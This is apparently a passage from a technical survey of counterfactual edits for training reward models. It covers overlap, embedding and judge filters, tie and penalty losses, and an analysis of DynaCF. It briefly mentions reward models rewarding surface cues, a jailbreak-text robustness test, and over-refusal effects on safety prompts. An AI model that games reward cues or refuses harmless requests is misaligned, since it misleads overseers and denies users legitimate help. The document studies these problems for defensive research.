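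Overlap does catch large omissions. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and discarded outputs too far from the original. One discarded output reported that a bank would cut 1,600 jobs but left out the 8.1 billion franc loss that preceded the cuts. An overlap filter would have a good chance of rejecting that sentence too. Liu and colleagues report how well reward models trained with DynaCF perform, but not how often the copies that pass the filter have lost content.

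### When the cue is part of the content

Even a perfect comparison of the two responses can give the wrong result, because whether an edit is valid can depend on the prompt.

Suppose the user asks for a packing list with one item per bullet. The formatting edit strips the bullets and leaves every word in place, so the overlap is 1.00. The edited response no longer follows the instruction, and a good reward model should lower its score. None of DynaCF's three steps uses the prompt, so the filter can't distinguish this case from one where the bullets were optional.

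The filter is also unlikely to catch the mistake if the comment rule deletes a code comment that contains a warning. Deleting `# Warning: an empty list raises an IndexError` from a 60-word response leaves an overlap of at least 0.88, above the threshold of 0.75, and removes no numbers.

Hedges are harder to classify. "A rash like this is probably harmless, but see a doctor if it spreads" tells a patient something different without the word "probably". Deleting that word leaves 13 of 14 words, so the edit passes. But a hedge can also be padding. He and colleagues list "credibility through quantified uncertainty" among six habits that may raise a response's score without improving the response. In their example, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is around 70%, with run-to-run variation of about 2 percentage points, and asks what performance to expect. The padded answer adds that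 there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, a figure that appears nowhere in the prompt. Mentioning the 2-point variation instead would have made the answer more useful, and an edit that deleted that figure would have removed content.

Catching such cases requires either a check that takes the prompt into account or a rule that skips the edit when the prompt mentions things such as lists, comments or risks. The rule is cruder but easier to verify.

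### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It can be high for "purchase" and "buy", which mean nearly the same thing but have no token overlap.

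Early evidence on how to set a threshold comes from research on adversarial examples, small edits designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. TextFooler accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.5.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked crowd workers to rate whether adversarial edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 as the minimum for an acceptable edit, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. One of them changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They then used people's ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds, 0.9 between each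 word and its replacement and 0.98 for the whole passage, and added a grammar checker.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The stricter thresholds improved the edits but left few of them. From 9,595 training reviews, the original settings produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter ones produced 825. Adding the larger set to a classifier's training data slightly lowered its accuracy, while adding the smaller set slightly raised it. These counts include only edits that also fooled a classifier, so they can't be used to predict how many padding removals would pass a similar filter.

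Morris and colleagues also removed the requirements one at a time. Without the word threshold, the success rate on Movie Review rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, even though every edited passage still had to score at least 0.98. This suggests that a single score for a whole passage allows many substitutions that a word-by-word comparison would reject.

More recently, Truong and colleagues used MPNet, a widely used embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81 for similarity, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" at 0.78. Embedding models learn a word's meaning largely from the words around it, and opposites appear in similar surroundings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this problem "negation blindness".

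This problem is worse in longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about grants that "may be available". A harmless change to "may very well be available" gave a similarity to the original of 0.96, but negating the sentence gave 0.98. The negated sentence would have met the 0.98 threshold that Morris and colleagues chose, although they used a different embedding model.

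Researchers still cite high similarity as evidence that their edits are safe. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses MPNet similarities close to 1 to argue that edited programming prompts largely kept their content. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.962 for its edits to test questions. This is weak evidence because a negated sentence can score 0.98, but *Brittlebench* has other safeguards. It defines an edit as safe if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost, and it describes extra checks by people and a language model on the four riskiest kinds of word edit.

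Truong and colleagues improved MPNet's handling of negation by training it further on sentences and their negated and hedged versions. The similarity of the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39. But their training treats a hedged sentence as close to the original, so it moves the embedding of "I will probably go to school" towards that of "I will go to school". The retrained model might therefore be no better at detecting that medical advice has lost the word "probably".

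### Entailment, tests and final answers

An entailment model, the kind of classifier described earlier, judges whether a premise implies a hypothesis. A program can check an edit by running this model in both directions. The edit has added no claims if the original implies the edited version, and has lost none if the edited version implies the original. The two-way test should reject an edit that deletes "probably" from "This rash is probably harmless", because the original doesn't imply "This rash is harmless", though the edited version does imply the original.

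This test also handles repetition better than overlap does. Removing the "In short" sentence from the egg answer should pass, since the two remaining cooking times imply everything in that sentence. A greeting is harder to judge, because "Great question!" contains no claim about eggs and the model may or may not treat it as implied. A developer would need to split a long response into individual claims and ignore the parts that contain none. Entailment models also learn shortcuts, as BERT did when Kaushik and colleagues trained it only on original examples.

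For code, a program can run the original and edited versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This catches errors that overlap can't detect. In the function that finds the largest number in a list, indenting `return best` by four more spaces moves it inside the loop. Every word and number stays the same, but `largest([3, 9, 4])` now returns 3 instead of 9.

Tests can miss errors on inputs they don't include. If an edit changed `best = numbers[0]` to `best = 0`, the function would still return 9 for that list, but it would return 0 for a list of negative numbers. Tests also check only the program's behaviour, so they can't show that an edit removed a warning or a useful explanation. And many coding answers contain fragments that won't run without the rest of the user's project.

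For mathematics, a program can check an edit by comparing final answers. It extracts the result from each version and rejects the edit if the results differ, treating 1,440 and 1440 as equal. This would catch a changed sign in the last line, but it can miss the removal of a central step, because the solution can still end with the right number. The check doesn't work for proofs, which have no final number to compare.

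An edit can keep a question's answer but change its meaning. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students reviewed 800 questions that a language model had edited, 200 from each of four datasets. They judged that the answer stayed the same for 91 to 99% of the questions, depending on the dataset, but that the meaning did for only 87 to 94%, with a gap of 3.5 to 5 percentage points on every dataset. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) also acknowledges this problem. In samples of 50, people agreed that the meaning was preserved for 98% and 94% of questions from two arithmetic datasets, but for only 88% from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no answers could easily stay the same after a large change to the question.

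### Language-model judges

A language model can read the prompt and both versions of the response, then judge whether anything important changed. This is the most flexible automatic check because the model can in principle detect a missing "not", a wrong unit or the removal of a list the user asked for.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tested a judge on edits that are mostly meant to preserve meaning. The judge classified every formatting edit, such as stripping Markdown, as preserving meaning, along with 74% of word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms. Tran also gave the judge edits known to change the content, and it accepted only 15% of those. This control is worth copying, because a judge that approved everything would also score 100% on harmless edits. The test used only six original texts, so the percentages are rough.

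Tran paired the judge with edit distance, a measure of how much of the text changed, because a "same meaning" verdict is not very informative if the text barely changed. Embedding similarity was less useful alongside the judge because it largely repeated the judge's verdicts. Its correlation with them was 0.57, compared with −0.37 for edit distance. A large edit distance still doesn't prove that the intended cue changed, since an edit could rewrite a paragraph and leave all its headings.

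The judge also made at least one odd decision when it accepted an edit that changed "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The edited question almost certainly no longer asks for the city's name.

Narrow instructions may make such mistakes less likely. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a language model checks edits meant to change one detail in a request. It accepts an edit only if the sole change is one replaced value and the replacement stays within a length limit. For example, it rejects changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" because that adds information. A judge of cue counterfactuals could have a similarly specific task, such as listing every fact, number, condition and warning in the original that is missing from the edit.

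Scores are harder to use than yes-or-no answers. A study by He and colleagues had two language models rate edits from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and little else. With a plain instruction, the first judge gave an average of 9.38 to edits that added a feature but only 7.97 to edits that removed one. The average for removals rose to 9.32 when the method first screened out unsuitable edits and marked the phrases to change. Removal therefore seems to be harder than addition, and it is what a cue counterfactual usually needs. But the first judge was the same model that wrote the edits. On a control set with random edits in place of removals, the first judge gave an average of 1.82 and the second gave 4.21. A cut-off chosen for one judge may therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another.

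### Human review

Human judges can check both demands of validity and take the prompt into account, but their answers depend on what they are asked. *Is BERT Really Robust?* asked judges whether an edited sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, and highlighted the differences.

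Even with the clearer question, agreement was limited. Ten raters judged each edit by choosing from five possible answers, and on average only about five raters chose the most common answer. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, the annotators of edited research papers disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions. Some of these edits added the word "significant", which can be a statistical claim or just emphasis.

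Having people review every edit is too expensive. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating, or $0.60 per edit with ten raters. At that rate, checking one edit for each of the 40,476 samples in DynaCF's training data would cost about $24,000, and probably more because those responses are often much longer than a film review.

Reviewing a sample of edits is practical and can show which rules are unsafe. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) used a sample of 381 to assess 38,692 edited coding tasks. The edits from one toolkit generally kept the meaning, while those from another sometimes damaged it, especially when they replaced words with synonyms or altered characters. A sample is particularly informative when the rules are fixed, because reviewers can trace each error to a pattern. The sample should also include rejected edits,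 since reviewing only accepted ones would not show that the filter had discarded the shortened egg answer.

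## Using counterfactuals in training: added pairs, penalties and probes

Developers can use checked counterfactuals in training in at least four ways, each with its own loss. The choice of loss matters most when an edit is bad, because with some losses the reward model learns the mistake directly, while with others it only learns less from a good pair.

### Four losses for one example

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to the earlier question about the number of minutes in a day. It gives 2.5 to the answer with the greeting, bold type and sign-off, 1.9 to the plain version, and 1.5 to a rejected response that says 1,400 minutes. The margin between the first answer and the rejected one is 1.0, so the ordinary loss is 0.31. The surface cues account for 0.6 points of that margin.

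| Use | Loss | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Tie label between the original and the counterfactual | −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], with d = 2.5 − 1.9 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual in place of the chosen response, old label kept | −log σ(1.9 − 1.5) | 0.51 |
| Penalty on the score difference | α × (2.5 − 1.9)² | 0.36α |
| Probe that sets the weight w of the original pair | w × [−log σ(2.5 − 1.5)] | 0.31w |

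The first three are usually added to the ordinary loss, while the fourth rescales it.

The tie loss is the average of two ordinary losses, one for a win by the original and one for a win by the counterfactual. Its minimum is 0.69, reached when the two scores are equal. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use it in their training method, Crome, and give it the same weight as the ordinary loss. Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, so a program that copied it would push tied scores apart. Crome's main version labels two responses as tied when they are placed under an unrelated question, where both are useless. The researchers also tried labelling a response and its paraphrase as tied, but warn that paraphrasing may accidentally change the content.

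*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the goal behind the tie label counterfactual invariance: the score stays the same whatever value the irrelevant feature takes.

Keeping the old label instead teaches the model that the plain answer beats the rejected one, but doesn't limit the gap between the plain and decorated versions. A model that scored the plain version 10, the decorated version 20 and the rejected response 0 would have almost no loss on either pair while still adding ten points for decoration. The edit can also make the old label wrong. If both responses had said 1,440 minutes and the annotator had picked the friendlier one, neither would be better after the edit. The tie label avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the rejected response.

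The penalty serves the same purpose as the tie label, and the two are nearly equivalent when the gap d is small, since the tie loss is then about 0.69 + d²/8. When the gap is large, the squared penalty has a stronger effect, because its gradient with respect to the gap keeps growing while that of the tie loss never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude.

This difference matters when an edit is bad. Suppose an edit deletes "never" from "You should never mix bleach with ammonia", and the reward model correctly gives the edited version a much lower score. A tie label would train the model to score the dangerous advice as highly as the safe advice. A squared penalty would do the same, and more strongly the larger the gap between the two scores. Keeping the old label would train the model to prefer the dangerous advice to the rejected response. With a probe, the drop in score would only reduce the original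 pair's weight, so the model would learn less from a good example but would not be trained on the bad one.

### A penalty on paraphrases

The best evidence on the penalty comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, who first measured how easily small changes in wording upset reward models. They altered the examples in RewardBench with 28 transformations in three groups:

| Group | How they made the changes | Examples |
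|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of a text, spaces around punctuation, "and true is true" repeated five times |
| Naturalistic | Language, translation and speech models, or random noise | A paraphrase by Llama 3 70B, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, typing errors |
| Domain-targeted | Programs and templates for one kind of prompt | Shorter variable names in Python, a different format for final answers, jailbreak text added to a harmful request |

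The controlled group and most of the domain-targeted group are rule-based edits, and the paraphrases are free-form rewrites. For back-translation, speech and word deletion, Wu and colleagues required an embedding similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is loose, since a negated sentence can score 0.98 with some embedding models.

They usually applied the same change to both responses and checked whether the reward model still ranked them correctly. Quotation marks around a response arguably make it worse, so a lower score could be fair, but the ranking should not change if both responses have them. A few tests were deliberately unfair, such as one that added the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one.

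Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench rankings on transformed examples, and all ten became less accurate. In many cases accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly on the more adversarial changes. Ordinary changes such as paraphrases and typos also caused large drops. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Among the seven classifiers, which output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original examples lost first place on 18 of the 28 transformations.

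A benchmark can hide this weakness. In every RewardBench mathematics example, the correct response gave its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising the box.

To train a more stable model, Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single responses. The reward model learned to predict the ratings, with an extra term for the paraphrase:

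loss = (score of original − human rating)² + α × (score of original − score of paraphrase)²

They set α to 10. If the rating is 4.0 and the model scores the original 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.5, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.09 = 0.90. A gap of 0.3 between the two scores adds as much to the loss as an error of about 0.95 in the predicted rating.

For comparison, they trained another model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra data, keeping the old ratings. Its loss in the same example would be 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. This loss also discourages gaps, because the sum of the two squared errors includes half the squared gap, but a weight of ½ is far smaller than 10. The table gives accuracy (%) on the original examples, followed by accuracy on the transformed ones.

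| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty gave the smallest drop in every row. On Chat Hard, which tests subtle differences, it cut the drop from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues describe as roughly halving it. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original examples, while accuracy on the transformed ones rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both sets. Wu and colleagues argue that quirks like the boxed answers inflate the original scores, so somewhat lower scores may do no harm. That is a fair point about mathematics,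 but accuracy on the originals fell least on Reasoning, the subset that contains the mathematics.

Although the penalty used only paraphrases, on Chat Hard it helped mainly with the other transformations. It nearly halved their average drop, from 17.1 to 8.9 points, but hardly changed the drop caused by paraphrasing (6.6 points before, 6.4 after). On Reasoning, the paraphrase drop grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. One possible explanation is that paraphrasing sometimes blurs the small difference that makes one response correct, in which case no reward model could recover it. The improvement on the other transformations is more encouraging, because the model was not trained on typing errors or stray quotation marks.

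To test whether a steadier reward model leads to better responses, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt, picked the top scorer with each reward model, and asked Llama 3 70B which pick was better. They also fine-tuned the language model on the picks and compared the resulting models. The penalised reward model did better in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases, so it might share some preferences with the penalised reward model, although Wu and colleagues report that controlling for length did not change the overall result.

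*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) extends the idea to reward models that judge a robot's progress on a task from images. It penalises the variance of the scores across several paraphrases of the instruction. With two versions, this is again the squared difference, divided by four. The penalty improved both consistency and accuracy. Averaging the scores over paraphrases at test time helped less and required several queries for every judgement.

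### How DynaCF turns a probe into a weight

DynaCF, the method whose edits and filter the previous sections described, never trains on its counterfactuals. It scores them with the current reward model and uses the results to decide how much each original pair should count. Write m for the margin of the original pair, and m₁, m₂ and so on for the margins after each counterfactual replaces the chosen response. Then:

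- margin change for copy k = |m − mₖ|
- flip for copy k = 1 if mₖ is below zero, and 0 otherwise
- sensitivity score s = average margin change + μ × share of copies that flip
- weight w = max(w_min, 1 − γ × s)
- loss = w × [−log σ(m)]

Liu and colleagues set γ to 1.0 and the minimum weight to 0.1, so no pair drops out. They don't give the value of μ, which controls how much a flip adds. They use the ordinary loss for the first 5% of training, then recalculate the weights as the model changes.

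Suppose a chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one 2.1, so that m = 0.4, and three counterfactuals have passed the filter:

| Edit | Score | Margin | Margin change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting removed | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tone neutralised | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Filler removed | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average margin change is 0.3, and a third of the copies flip. If μ is 0.3, the sensitivity score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the weight is 0.6, which reduces the pair's loss from 0.51 to 0.31. If μ is 1, the weight is 0.37. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose μ, and the choice changes the weight substantially.

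The rejected response affects only the flips. Its score appears in both m and mₖ, so it cancels out of the margin change, which is the difference between the scores of the chosen response and its edited copy.

An implementation has to treat the weight as a constant when computing gradients. The weight falls as the model becomes more sensitive to formatting, and a lower weight reduces the loss. If gradients also passed through the weight, training could lower the loss by making the model more sensitive to formatting.

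Even when implemented correctly, DynaCF is indirect. A tie label pushes the two versions' scores together, but DynaCF only reduces the influence of pairs that currently look suspicious and relies on the remaining pairs to teach the model to judge content.

### Four weaknesses of the sensitivity score

The formula compares margin changes with fixed numbers, but reward model scores have no fixed scale. Doubling every score doubles every margin change without affecting the rankings. A pair with an average margin change of 0.3 and no flips has a weight of 0.7. If the scores double, its weight falls to 0.4, and if they triple, it falls to the minimum of 0.1, even though the cue still accounts for the same share of the margin.

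Scores tend to spread out during training, because a wider margin always lowers the loss on a correctly ranked pair. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes that if a player has won at least once and never lost, the estimated strength is infinite. This applies to many chosen responses, which appear in one comparison and win it. A neural network trained for one pass over the data won't approach this extreme, but its later margins will probably be larger than its early ones. Most weights could then fall towards the minimum, where the formula no longer separates sensitive pairs from the rest. Dividing each margin change by the typical size of the margins in the batch would remove this problem.

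The scale also affects one of DynaCF's diagnostics. Liu and colleagues report that edits change the margins less after DynaCF training than after ordinary training, but smaller scores would produce the same result without any change in what the model relies on. They also found fewer flips, which is better evidence because rescaling can't turn a positive margin negative.

A separate flaw is that the flip indicator records a flip whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was negative too. If the model wrongly ranks a pair with a margin of −0.5 and the edit leaves the margin unchanged, no preference has flipped, yet the pair gets the full flip penalty. Such pairs have a high loss (0.97 here) because the model has something to learn from them, and DynaCF reduces their weight. This may sometimes help, since some of these pairs are mislabelled, but then part of the benefit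 would come from giving noisy labels less weight, not from addressing surface cues. Requiring the original margin to be positive would fix the indicator, and comparing the two versions would show how much of the gain came from down-weighting noisy labels.

The margin change also ignores whether the score rose or fell. If removing filler raises the score, the model already penalizes filler and scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one despite it. That pair is good to learn from, but DynaCF treats it as if the score had fallen.

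The fourth weakness comes from editing only the chosen response. Imagine a reward model that adds 0.8 to any response with a bulleted list, and three pairs in which the chosen response's content is worth 0.5 more than the rejected one's:

| Which response has a list | Original margin | Margin after stripping the chosen response | Margin after stripping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
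| Chosen only | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected only | −0.3 | No list to strip | 0.5 |

In the first pair, the list can't explain the preference because both responses have one. But stripping the list from only the chosen response creates a formatting difference. The margin moves by 0.8 and becomes negative, so DynaCF adds the flip penalty. In the second pair, the list does help the chosen response, and the margin also moves by 0.8 but stays positive. DynaCF therefore gives the first pair, which is harmless, a lower weight than the second, which is suspicious.

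Stripping both responses would separate the two cases, because the first margin would stay at 0.5 while the second would fall from 1.3 to 0.5. DynaCF already compares the responses before it makes the length edit, and it could do the same for formatting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they probe only chosen responses and suggest probing rejected ones too in future work.

### DynaCF's results

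These flaws don't mean the method fails, since a crude weight can still be better than none. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, starting from the language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters). They trained one version of each with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and another with DynaCF, each for one pass over the data. The table gives accuracy (%).

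| Model and loss | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The largest gains were on Hard, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The smaller model improved by 8.7 points, from below chance to exactly chance, and the larger model improved by 4.6 points. Accuracy on Easy barely changed, which suggests that the models had not simply learned to penalize long, formatted answers, since that would have lowered accuracy there. On RewardBench 2, the larger model gained only 0.1 points.

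These are also fairly weak reward models for this dataset. Wang and colleagues, who collected HelpSteer3-Preference, reached 82.4% on RM-Bench with their own. The gains might be smaller for a model that starts out stronger, as they were smaller for the 8B model than for the 4B.

Liu and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across runs. Training the same reward model with a different random seed gives slightly different results, so a small gain could be luck. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained each reward model in *Patterning in Practice* five times. On Hard, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for ordinary training and 2.5 for their debiasing method. If DynaCF's runs varied similarly, the difference between one ordinary run and one DynaCF run would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The gain of 8.7 points is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be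 luck, but the gain of 4.6 is less certain. For overall accuracy, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with gains of 4.1 and 2.0. This is only a rough guide, since the models and data were different.

### Weights from a benchmark

Patterning, the debiasing method in that paper, also reweights preference pairs but calculates the weights differently. The team first trains an ordinary reward model, then samples many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard. The team measures this relationship for each of 74,508 training pairs, calculates the weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and trains a new model with them. About 5% of the weights are negative, and for those pairs the program swaps the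 chosen and rejected labels.

Patterning does not edit the training data, but it still depends on counterfactuals because the styled responses in RM-Bench are rewrites by a language model.

With a Gemma 2 9B model, patterning raised accuracy on Hard from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered it on Easy from 87.6% to 73.6%, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. Setting separate targets for each kind of prompt gave 52.6% on Hard and 82.0% on Easy. This raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. DynaCF's results look better here because it improved accuracy on Hard without reducing it on Easy. DynaCF also doesn't use RM-Bench to set its weights, so RM-Bench is a fairer test of DynaCF than of patterning.

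The patterning experiments support one of DynaCF's main assumptions, that the weights should depend on the model's behaviour and not only on visible features of the text. Patterning tended to give less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). When Wang and colleagues set the weights by length alone, accuracy was higher on Hard than on Easy, and the RewardBench 2 score fell much more.

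### When to measure sensitivity

Liu and colleagues varied how often the program recalculated the sensitivity scores, using the 4B model:

| Sensitivity measured | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary loss) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after the warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Repeatedly, at frequency 0.20 | 44.1 | 70.6 |
| Repeatedly, at frequency 0.10 | 46.3 | 71.8 |
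| Repeatedly, at frequency 0.05 | 48.4 | 72.6 |
| Throughout training (full DynaCF) | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Each of these results seems to come from a single run, but the steady rise over six settings is more convincing than any one comparison. Weights based on old measurements were worse than no weights. Liu and colleagues explain that before training the model has not formed the preferences that the probes are meant to test. The flip indicator probably makes this worse. The new output layer is still untrained then, so about half of the margins should be negative by chance, and those pairs would tend to get the flip penalty throughout training.

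The success of frequent updates has another possible explanation. If margins grow during training, the full version gradually lowers most of the weights, which may act like a smaller step size late in training. DynaCF divides the loss by the number of pairs in the batch, not by the sum of their weights, so nothing compensates for the decrease. Weights fixed at the start can't have this effect. The paper doesn't include a simple control for this, which would be to calculate the weights as usual and then shuffle them among the pairs in each batch. If the shuffled version did as well, the benefit would not come from identifying the right pairs.

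The length of the warm-up mattered less. The average score over RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 was 74.0 with no warm-up, 74.9 with the standard 5% and 74.3 with 10%.

### Probes compared with added pairs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the counterfactuals would be more useful as training examples. They put each counterfactual in place of the chosen response, kept the old label, and added the ordinary loss on these new pairs with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

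| Training of the 4B model | Average of the three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 71.9 |
| DynaCF, counterfactuals as probes only | 74.9 |
| DynaCF with added pairs, weight 0.1 | 74.4 |
| DynaCF with added pairs, weight 0.3 | 73.8 |

The added pairs made the results slightly worse on all three benchmarks, and more so at the higher weight. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using counterfactuals only as probes. But both models trained with added pairs still scored well above the one trained with the ordinary loss, and a difference of 0.5 points could easily be noise. The experiment also tested only one alternative, keeping the old label, which can become wrong after an edit and doesn't require the original and edited versions to score the same. It therefore gives little evidence about how a tie label or a penalty would have done with the same edits, and it includes no model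 trained on the added pairs without DynaCF's weights.

Wu and colleagues report broadly similar results on a different dataset. On transformed examples, training on paraphrases with the old rating gave lower accuracy than the penalty in every subset. Neither paper compares a penalty with a probe, so it is still unclear which works better.

### The rule ablation and the safety scores

Liu and colleagues tested whether DynaCF's separate rules for mathematics and code help by first using the default rules for every sample, then adding the other two sets. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy (%) on each part of RM-Bench.

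| Rules | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss) | 65.5 | 67.3 | 62.6 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| Default only | 70.4 | 67.9 | 62.8 | 84.9 | 71.5 |
| Default and mathematics | 70.7 | 69.1 | 62.9 | 86.5 | 72.3 |
| Default and code | 70.8 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 85.7 | 72.0 |
| All three | 71.2 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 88.7 | 73.1 |

The mathematics rules raised the mathematics score by 1.2 points and the code rules raised the code score by 0.7, as intended. But the biggest change from "default only" to "all three" was in Safety, which rose from 84.9 to 88.7 and accounted for more than half of the overall gain. This is odd because safety examples use the default rules in both versions.

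With only the default rules, the program applies edits meant for chat to mathematics and code, and some of these edits will damage the content. The reward model's score correctly drops, but the program wrongly gives those samples less weight. Correcting the rules changes what the model learns from these samples, and this might indirectly affect the results on safety prompts. But it's hard to see why the effect on safety prompts would be three times as large as the effect on mathematics.

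Random variation seems at least as likely, because safety scores can be very unstable. The safety prompts in RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, include 284 harmful requests for which the correct response is a refusal. The other 157 only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is a full answer rather than a refusal. A small shift in how the model scores refusals can therefore change many results.

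For example, accuracy on the Easy comparisons for harmless requests fell by 44.1 points after patterning. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to about 2,100 of the 74,508 training pairs, those in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning tends to give less weight to pairs with a long chosen response, so it weakened the examples that teach a model not to refuse without reason. Even with ordinary training, accuracy on the Hard comparisons for these requests had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across seeds.

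HelpSteer3-Preference has no separate safety subset, so DynaCF's reward models probably learn about refusals from relatively few pairs, and the same instability could affect them. In the main results, the 4B model gained 8.2 points on Safety, its largest gain among RM-Bench's four kinds of prompt, but the 8B model gained only 1.1. Chat improved more consistently, by 5.7 points for the 4B model and 4.0 for the 8B. The ablation therefore modestly supports separate rules for mathematics and code, but repeated runs are needed to confirm most of the apparent benefit.

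### The cost of scoring counterfactuals

DynaCF makes all its edits before training starts, so the extra work during training is scoring them. Liu and colleagues put the total work during training at 1.12 times the ordinary amount for the 4B model and 1.13 times for the 8B model.

These figures are lower than a rough calculation would suggest. Training on a text usually takes about three times as much computation as only scoring it. If scoring one text takes one unit, training on an ordinary pair takes about six. Scoring three counterfactuals would add three more, making the total 1.5 times as large. DynaCF uses a memory-saving technique that repeats part of the work and raises the figure for an ordinary pair to about eight units, but the ratio would still be almost 1.4. A ratio of 1.12 would fit an average of about one scored counterfactual per pair, or fewer.

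Another possible explanation is how the paper measured the overhead. It compared the number of operations the hardware completed per hour, which fell from 132.4 to 118.7 trillion for the 4B model, rather than total training time. If the count includes the operations used to score counterfactuals, total training time rose by more than 12%.

A tie label or a penalty would probably take more computation per counterfactual than a probe, because the model has to learn from the edited text as well as score it. Adding one counterfactual for each pair would add about three units of computation to the original six, or 50%. A developer could score three probes with the same computation.

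## Samples with no valid counterfactual

A sample has no valid counterfactual if the rules find nothing to edit or the filter rejects every edit they make. DynaCF then sets the sample's sensitivity score to zero, and the sample keeps its full weight of 1. Liu and colleagues chose this fallback to avoid penalising samples they could not reliably probe. It is a sensible default for a single sample, but it gives the same weight to responses with no surface cues and to responses whose cues are too large to remove.

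### Two causes with the same result

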